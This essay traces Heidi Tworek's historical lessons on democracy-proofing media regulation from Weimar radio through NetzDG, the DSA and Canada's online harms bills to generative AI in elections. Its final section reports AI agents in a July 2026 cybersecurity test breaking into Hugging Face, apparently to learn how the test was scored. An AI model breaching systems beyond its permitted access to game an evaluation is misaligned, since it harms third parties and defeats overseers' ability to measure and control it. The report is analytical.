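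The time mattered because Germany held an election on 5 March 1933, five weeks after Hitler's appointment. In a 2015 study, the economist Maja Adena and colleagues compared areas with better and worse radio reception. They found that access to radio lowered the Nazi vote between 1929 and 1932, when political news on the radio leaned against the party, and that this effect reversed within the five weeks before the 1933 election. The result supports Tworek's claim that the Nazis benefited from inheriting control of radio. It also suggests that state-supervised radio had helped the republic until then, and it fits poorly with her doubts about how far media change votes.

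The Nazis also used inherited powers against the press. Their February decree rested on Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, an emergency clause that earlier governments had used to ban newspapers. Tworek's argument therefore applies to any broad power over speech, whether or not the state runs the medium.

Britain is a useful comparison because the BBC became a public corporation in 1927. Tworek describes radio in Germany, Britain and the United States as surprisingly similar in the 1920s, then diverging in the 1930s over news, state intervention and international ambitions. The BBC's history shows that public broadcasting doesn't have to end in propaganda. But no anti-democratic government ever took over the BBC, so the British case cannot show whether the BBC's safeguards would have held.

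### The rival lesson of militant democracy

Karl Loewenstein, a political scientist who fled Germany after the Nazi takeover, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He argued in 1937 that democracies were too reluctant to restrict the rights of people who meant to abolish democracy. Democratic procedure, he wrote, was "the Trojan horse by which the enemy enters the city." He proposed "militant democracy", which meant passing laws against the specific techniques fascists used.

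In *The digital "militant democracy"*, Langensteiner (2022) sees this theory reflected in West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, which allows bans on parties that work against the democratic order. West Germany banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

The 284 press bans count against Loewenstein's account because they show that Weimar did restrict its enemies' speech. His supporters can reply that the bans were brief and the government's resolve was weak. In April 1932 the government banned the Nazi stormtroopers, but Papen's cabinet lifted the ban two months later. That episode also supports Tworek, since it shows that a defence controlled by ministers lasts only as long as they want it to.

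The two lessons are compatible in practice, because Loewenstein's is about whom a democracy should restrain and Tworek's is about who holds the power to do it. West Germany was willing to restrict anti-democratic parties, but it kept both party bans and broadcasting out of the government's control. Under the Basic Law, only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party, so a chancellor cannot ban a rival's party alone. In 1961 the same court stopped Chancellor Konrad Adenauer from setting up a federally controlled television channel.

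### What NetzDG required

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, or NetzDG, revived this debate. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, defended the law by invoking the Nazi past and the tradition of militant democracy. One poll found that 87 percent of Germans approved of it, but journalists, activists, academics and technology companies objected strongly.

*An Analysis of Germany's NetzDG Law* (Tworek and Leerssen, 2019) describes a law that covered social networks with more than two million users in Germany. The law created no new speech offences, but made the networks enforce 22 existing provisions of the criminal code, including those against insult and incitement to hatred. Each network had to offer a complaints procedure, remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours, and remove other illegal posts within seven days. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year had to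 publish a report every six months.

Fines under Germany's NetzDG could reach €50 million. Tworek's essay for general readers makes the law sound harsher than it was, because she describes a 24-hour deadline for all illegal posts and a fine for each post. Echikson and Knodt (2018) explain in *Germany's NetzDG* that the fines were for systemic failure to delete illegal content.

### Did NetzDG cause over-removal?

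Critics expected platforms to delete too much, because judging whether a post is an illegal insult takes legal skill and time, while deleting it is easy and avoids the risk of a fine. The law did not require a court order before a post was removed, and it gave the user no clear way to appeal.

According to the companies' first reports, YouTube removed about 27 percent of the items that users reported under the law in the first half of 2018, Facebook 21 percent and Twitter 11 percent. Echikson and Knodt found neither mass requests for removal nor a general habit of deleting posts before checking them. But outsiders can't examine the individual posts from these reports, so they can't tell whether a company that rejected most complaints still deleted many lawful posts.

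Tworek and Leerssen found other problems with the figures. Facebook received less than a hundredth as many complaints as YouTube or Twitter, largely because its complaint form was on a separate page that took several clicks to reach. The companies also checked each complaint against their own community guidelines before checking it against German law, and Google reported that most of its removals were based on those guidelines. NetzDG may therefore have mainly made companies enforce their own rules faster, though it did get their attention. A government study in early 2017 found that YouTube deleted 90 percent of criminal content within 24 hours, Facebook 39 percent and Twitter 1 percent.

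Critics also feared that deletions would attract attention to the deleted posts. In the first days of 2018, Twitter and Facebook removed a post by Beatrix von Storch, a politician from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). Newspapers widely discussed the removal and what she had written, and the AfD used the removal to argue that the authorities were silencing the party. One journalist called this "the Storch effect". The case shows that a removal can backfire when the speaker is famous. An unknown user's deleted post gets no such coverage, so the case is a poor guide to the law's usual effect.

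It is even harder to tell whether the law reduced hate speech. Germany's domestic intelligence agency said the law hindered far-right recruitment but published no data. For *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech*, Griffin interviewed civil society groups, who saw little impact on how common or visible hate speech was. She argues that deleting posts addresses only one of several causes. For example, a leaked Facebook study from 2016 found that more than a third of the large political groups in Germany promoted hate speech, and that Facebook's recommendations had prompted 64 percent of the people who joined. Deleting posts would not stop a platform from recommending the groups, which supports Tworek's emphasis on business structures.

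### Could a hostile government have used it?

NetzDG did better on democracy-proofing than Weimar radio. Ministers could not order a platform to remove a post, and the platforms had to apply offences that courts had interpreted for decades. But a future parliament could have added offences to the list, and the companies would already have had the staff and procedures to enforce them. The Federal Office of Justice, which imposed the fines, also answers to the justice minister.

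Russia copied passages from Germany's NetzDG in mid-2017, before the law was fully in force. Tworek has since argued that NetzDG may have undermined democracy abroad while defending it at home. Russia could have censored the internet without the German example, so the law probably gave it a convenient justification rather than a new motive. Even so, a democracy that writes a speech law should expect other governments to cite it.

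The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024, and Germany repealed nearly all of NetzDG that May. Several differences between the two laws matter for Tworek's argument.

| | NetzDG as passed in 2017 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide on a complaint | 24 hours or 7 days | No fixed limit, but decisions must be timely and careful |
| Appeals for users | No clear procedure | Complaint to the platform, then an out-of-court body |
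| Largest fine | €50 million | 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover |
| Data for researchers | Public reports only | Approved researchers can request data from the largest platforms |
| Main supervisor of the largest platforms | German Federal Office of Justice | European Commission |

The DSA also makes the largest platforms assess the risks their own systems create, including the systems that recommend content. Supervision from Brussels makes it harder for one national government to take over enforcement. This protection is incomplete, because national law still determines much of what counts as illegal. A government that criminalised criticism of itself could try to use the complaints system against its opponents, although EU law and the courts would limit its ability to do so.

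### Transparency before intervention

Tworek prefers that governments make platforms disclose how they work before regulating what people post. She has praised a 2019 French proposal for a regulator that would enforce transparency, give researchers access to data and involve civil society. Such a regulator would leave a later government less power over speech to misuse. She acknowledges that this will disappoint people who have suffered serious abuse online, but argues that less interventionist rules may protect democracy better in the long run.

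Tworek and Leerssen suggested that platforms could tell users about a complaint before deciding on it, so that users could defend their posts, and that an independent body could hear appeals. They also suggested that governments could support a repository of deleted posts and complaints from several platforms, which would let researchers check whether companies were deleting lawful speech.

The repository itself needs democracy-proofing, because a central collection of posts that people have reported as illegal would be valuable to a government looking for its critics. Tworek and Leerssen recommend access procedures like those for confidential medical records, but a hostile government could change those procedures. Deleting users' identities before posts enter the collection would be safer, though it would make some research harder.

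Another proposal is to create social media councils, where platforms, governments and civil society would meet regularly to share information and discuss new approaches. Tworek co-edited a 2023 report on such councils in the Americas for the Hamburg media institute named after Bredow. A council can give outsiders a voice without giving ministers control over posts. How well it resists political pressure would depend on who appoints and pays its members.

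### Canada's online harms bills

In 2021 the Canadian government proposed something close to the German model, under which platforms would remove harmful content within 24 hours. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Role of Private Online Spaces in Platform Governance* describes how later consultations moved policy towards a broader duty for platforms to act responsibly. Tworek took part in this rethinking as a member of the government's Expert Advisory Group on Online Safety in 2022. The government introduced an online harms bill, C-63, in 2024, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

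Its successor is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and impose a duty of care on large social media platforms and major AI chatbots. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), platforms would have to bar under-16s from holding accounts until the commission approved the platforms' safety plans. In early December 2026 a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year.

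The bill omits NetzDG's most controversial feature, the requirement that platforms remove hate speech. Platforms would instead have to address hate speech in their safety plans, for example by not recommending it. Taylor Owen, Tworek's frequent co-editor, asked Conservative members of the committee, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?" Opponents reply that large fines would still push companies to delete lawful posts, as critics in Germany feared NetzDG would.

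The bill's main weakness by the standard of democracy-proofing is how much it leaves undecided. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, counts 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the commission. They include which platforms the law covers and what those platforms must do about harmful content. A later cabinet could change the rules left to cabinet without passing a new law. Schuler (2026) reports in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that the digital rights group OpenMedia has asked the committee to strengthen the commission's independence.

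There is a case for flexibility, since Tworek and Leerssen themselves called a law "a rather static instrument" for a field that changes quickly. Parliament could fix the limits in the act, such as what counts as harmful content, and still allow flexibility by leaving technical details to an independent commission. The age checks raise a similar concern, because some users would have to show identity documents or submit to a face scan, and a later government could seek access to any records the companies kept.

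Tworek's proposals depend on civil society groups being independent enough to represent the public. She addresses their funding in "Shaping Online Harms Policy: Civil Society and Tech Funding in Canada", published with Elizabeth Dubois and Grace Spicer-Pilon in September 2026. Technology companies already fund some of the groups in these debates. The Global Network Initiative, which warned that NetzDG threatened democratic discourse, received money from Google and Facebook. Its objections may have been right, and many independent groups shared them. Still, legislators need to know who funds a witness, just as Hugenberg's readers would have benefited from knowing who owned their news. *Exploring the Influence of Big Tech Lobbying on Canadian Tech Policy* (2026) describes a more deceptive practice, in which companies mobilise seemingly grassroots opposition to policies they dislike. A social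 media council would be open to the same tactic if it did not require members to disclose their funding.

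## What Tworek says about AI, and how far the history reaches

Canada's Safe Social Media Act would also cover AI chatbots, so the debate about platforms has become partly about AI. Tworek's main publications on AI address the narrower question of how generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) affects elections.

### Two studies of AI in elections

Commentators predicted that 2024 would be a year of "deepfake elections", full of fabricated recordings and images of real people. *Harmful Hallucinations* (2024) examined how the technology was affecting elections and how governments should respond. Spencer McKay and Chris Tenove led the paper and Tworek was one of four co-authors, so the conclusions are not hers alone.

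The paper starts with what democracies need from elections, such as reliable information, mutual respect and effective representation. It then covers how generative AI could help or damage each of these, with recent examples of misuse from France, India, Slovakia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It describes three kinds of harm. The first is deception, such as imitating a politician's voice to mislead voters. The second is pollution of the information environment, by chatbots that confidently give wrong answers and by low-quality material in bulk. The third is harassment, including fake sexual images of candidates.

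In almost every case, people were using an old technique that AI had made cheaper. The team judged that the risks outweighed the benefits but were manageable, and found little evidence that anyone had yet used AI to improve an election.

Catching the people responsible is harder. In January 2024 a political consultant arranged calls to New Hampshire voters that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice. Investigators soon identified him and a federal regulator fined him $6 million, though a jury acquitted him of state criminal charges in 2025. In Slovakia a fake recording of a party leader circulated just before the 2023 election, and a year later nobody knew who had made it. Tenove said in a University of British Columbia interview, *Protecting elections in the age of generative AI*, that the Slovak outcome was more common worldwide.

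McKay and colleagues recommend that laws target specific harmful content, such as false information about how to vote, whether or not AI produced it. They want governments to require transparency from AI companies because their voluntary commitments "lack teeth". They support more work on watermarks, signals that mark a file as AI-generated, but expect skilled deceivers to evade them. They also ask officials not to overstate the danger, since alarm can itself weaken trust in an election and discourage people from taking part.

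Tenove, McKay and Tworek are more worried in the team's second study, *Canadian Policy Responses to Artificial Intelligence–Generated Threats to Democratic Elections* (April 2026). They consider the same three harms and still hold that AI has not yet decisively changed an election, but they now expect it to be a major challenge for democracy. They cite experiments as well as real cases.

The article examines which responses Canada could adopt. It uses the "multiple-streams" framework, in which a policy becomes possible when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together. It sorts the proposals into disclosure rules, bans and takedowns of particular content, and comprehensive regulation of AI systems. It concludes that some policies of the first two kinds are feasible soon, but that comprehensive regulation is unlikely unless the politics change significantly.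 It also argues that no single policy would make people properly accountable for the harms. The Safe Social Media Act followed two months later, and it goes further than a labelling rule but is far from a general AI law.

### Old interference, new methods

Two of Tworek's other recent works leave AI out, yet they explain the historical thinking behind her caution. The first is her October 2024 submission to Canada's public inquiry into foreign interference. Tworek, in *Summary Report*, lists five things that digital media changed:

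- Publishing and spreading messages has become much easier.
- People can make more money from false stories.
- Detailed data allow finer targeting.
- More conversation happens in private spaces, such as messaging apps.
- Material disappears quickly, so researchers struggle to establish what people saw.

The motives for interference are much older. Russia interfered in the election of a Polish king in 1697, and states still use information to interfere because it is cheap.

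Tworek and Tenove applied the same approach to Canada in *Foreign threats loom over Canada elections*, published in April 2025, three months after their CIGI essay *Much of the World Voted in 2024. But What Did We Learn?* They recall that, to win a railway contract, the shipping magnate Hugh Allan spent more than $350,000 of mostly American money in the 1872 election campaign. In 1962 the Kennedy administration helped the Liberals by providing a pollster. Foreign money can now arrive through online donations or cryptocurrency. Romanian prosecutors, for example, accused a businessman of using TikTok's "gifts" feature to send $879,000 to 265 people in support of a far-right presidential candidate in 2024.

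These cases support a recommendation in the submission that governments first ask which existing laws cover a problem and whether anyone enforces them, and write new laws only for what is left. Canada already bans foreign funding of election campaigns, so to deal with secret payments through TikTok, it needs better detection more than a new offence.

### What past media did to votes

Tworek also told the inquiry that it is difficult to measure how a particular piece of information affects a person. She added that politicians' beliefs about the effect sometimes matter more than the effect itself, because politicians act on those beliefs when they pass laws. The German elites in *News from Germany* based expensive policies on such beliefs.

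Research on Weimar voters, such as Bernhard Fulda's study of the town that defied its only newspaper, gives her some support. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (2018), Peter Selb and Simon Munzert compared changes in the Nazi vote between places where Hitler spoke and similar places where he did not. They found that his speeches had a negligible effect across five national elections, except in the April 1932 presidential run-off, which followed an unusually short and one-sided campaign.

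Maja Adena and colleagues, however, found that radio did change votes, first against the Nazis and then for them. In both studies that found an effect, one side dominated the campaign or the airwaves. That can't be the whole explanation, since Fulda's town had only one newspaper. The evidence supports the narrow point that the number of people who saw a message is a poor guide to how many changed their vote, but not a general rule that media fail to persuade.

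The same problem affects counts of AI misuse. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) found reports of 60 AI disinformation campaigns across 151 elections in 2023 and 2024. This measures how often people tried to use AI, not whether they succeeded. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that the effects people predicted for 2024 did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

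The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* explains why. AI content must reach an audience and then persuade it, and cheaper production guarantees neither. The essay acknowledges that AI content could have more influence where few other messages circulate. It also doubts that a flood of AI content would do much damage, so it disagrees with Tworek's team about the second of their three harms.

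### Evidence that chatbots persuade

The best evidence against Tworek's caution comes from experiments in which people talked with chatbots. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical video advertisements. In similar experiments before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

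Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. The most persuasive chatbots filled their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

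These effects are large for political persuasion, but a shift on an attitude scale does not necessarily change a vote. The researchers also recruited people to talk with the chatbot, whereas a real campaign would have to get voters to start the conversation and keep reading while its opponents did the same.

Soon after *Harmful Hallucinations* appeared, Tworek told a parliamentary committee in Ottawa that generative AI was "pervasive, but not necessarily persuasive." This still looks right for the deepfakes and automated text of 2024, but it is a poor guide to chatbots, which can answer a voter's particular objection in a way no newspaper or broadcast could. In a 2024 essay in Policy Options, members of the same team argued that enthusiasts and critics were both exaggerating AI's near-term power, but models have improved enormously since then. The team's 2026 article, which cites experimental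 evidence, describes the risk better.

Chatbots also combine two of the changes that Tworek described to the inquiry. The conversation is private, and outsiders usually have no record of it. If a company's chatbot favoured one candidate, researchers could test it but could not easily learn what it had told millions of voters.

A fake sexual image can drive a candidate out of politics even if every viewer knows it is fake, because harassment does not depend on persuasion. Tworek has studied the abuse of Canadian candidates since 2019, and she told the committee that women are particular targets. She pointed to British Columbia's Intimate Images Protection Act as one remedy. Doubts about media effects are no reason to delay this kind of law.

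### From radio to AI

Tworek also discusses AI in her Ottawa testimony, published on openparliament.ca. She divides her remarks into past, present and future, with German attempts to influence world politics by radio as the past and generative AI as the future. The link between them is that disinformation persists from one technology to the next, so governments need lasting measures such as education, transparency and research. She does not compare how radio and AI work, who owns them or how states control them. The comparisons that follow are therefore inferences from her history, and she may not agree with them.

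### Chips, cloud services and models as bottlenecks

A chatbot resembles a news agency more closely than a social network does, because it supplies the words itself. The costs are similar too. Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can afford to compete, but a developer can spread the cost over millions of users, as an agency did over its newspapers.

There are also bottlenecks in the supply of chips and computing power for AI models. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide well over half of the world's cloud computing, which other companies rent to run their software. Google's strategy resembles Hugenberg's. It designs its own chips, runs them in its own data centres, trains its own models and offers them through its own search engine.

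Many businesses build their products on another company's model. Their customers may not know whose model it is, much as readers of a provincial German paper did not know who had written its news. A change at the supplier can affect all of these products at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. Tworek's emphasis on owners and business structures is useful here because correcting each reply would have left the instruction in place.

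The comparison is limited because the old agencies divided the world into exclusive territories, whereas the leading AI companies compete for the same customers. Developers also release open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, while newspapers had no equivalent way to run Reuters for themselves. Open models make access to models less of a bottleneck, but access to chips remains one. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and China has put more effort into making its own, much as Germany once turned to wireless.

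### Powers that a later government could misuse

Governments already influence what models produce. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". A purchasing rule gives a government much less control than owning the radio stations, but a later administration could reinterpret "neutrality" without asking Congress.

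Control over a model may also be harder to notice than control over posts. When Facebook and Twitter removed Beatrix von Storch's post, newspapers reported it. If officials quietly persuaded a company to change how its model answered questions about a minister, users would have no deleted post to point to. Democracy-proofing AI would therefore need to include public records of governments' instructions to developers, and independent researchers who ask models the same questions every month.

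In the submission to the inquiry, Tworek recommends asking how an authoritarian regime might copy and misuse a policy, and how an uncooperative company might respond to it. A duty to publish the results of safety tests does well on the first question because it gives officials no say over what a model tells people. A power to forbid "false" political answers would fail that question. The publication duty does worse on the second question, since a company could publish tests that reveal very little.

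Her own centre has seen how attractive such powers look in a crisis. In September 2025 Tworek and Tenove led two sessions of an exercise about an election in an invented country, Cascadia, whose election agency had just gained the power to order takedowns. According to *Stress-Testing AI Threats to Elections*, by Mathews, Sawyer and colleagues, the organisers introduced sexualised deepfakes of candidates and then, late in the campaign, an AI-assisted rumour that the ballot-counting machines were defective. Participants thought the rumour was the greater threat. Support for the takedown power rose from 3.8 to 4.1 out of 5 in one session and from 3.4 to 3.5 in the other. Only 27 people answered, so these changes could easily be due to chance, and participants also discussed the risks of takedowns. Still, the exercise resembles the Weimar case, in which officials extended their control of radio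 in response to emergencies that seemed just as urgent.

*Harmful Hallucinations* calls state-led regulation "necessary". That is consistent with this warning if the state regulates how companies test and explain their models, and bans only narrow categories of content. False polling dates and sexual deepfakes are good candidates for bans because courts can define them without judging anyone's political opinions.

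### Standards for systems and rules for outputs

The ITU's history suggests that countries will agree on technical standards for AI more easily than on what content AI may produce. This is probably right for standards that everyone gains from following, such as common methods of testing or reporting faults. It applies less well to watermarks, although they look like a technical matter. A telegraph office needed the common standard to exchange messages, but someone who makes a deepfake gains by leaving out the watermark and can use an open-weight model to do it, so the burden of complying falls on honest users.

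Global rules for AI outputs would face the same disagreements as global rules for posts, and a developer that imposed its own norms everywhere could make the same mistakes as Meta. But a developer can adjust a model's answers for each country, which the ITU's delegates could not do with a universal code. That would respect local differences, but it would also let each government demand specific changes to the answers given in its country.

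### Agents that act without instruction

Cable companies, news agencies and radio stations carried messages that a person had decided to send. An AI agent, which plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, can take steps that nobody requested. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Asking who owned the business and what the owner wanted from it, as Tworek does with Hugenberg, would lead an investigator to OpenAI but would not explain the attack.
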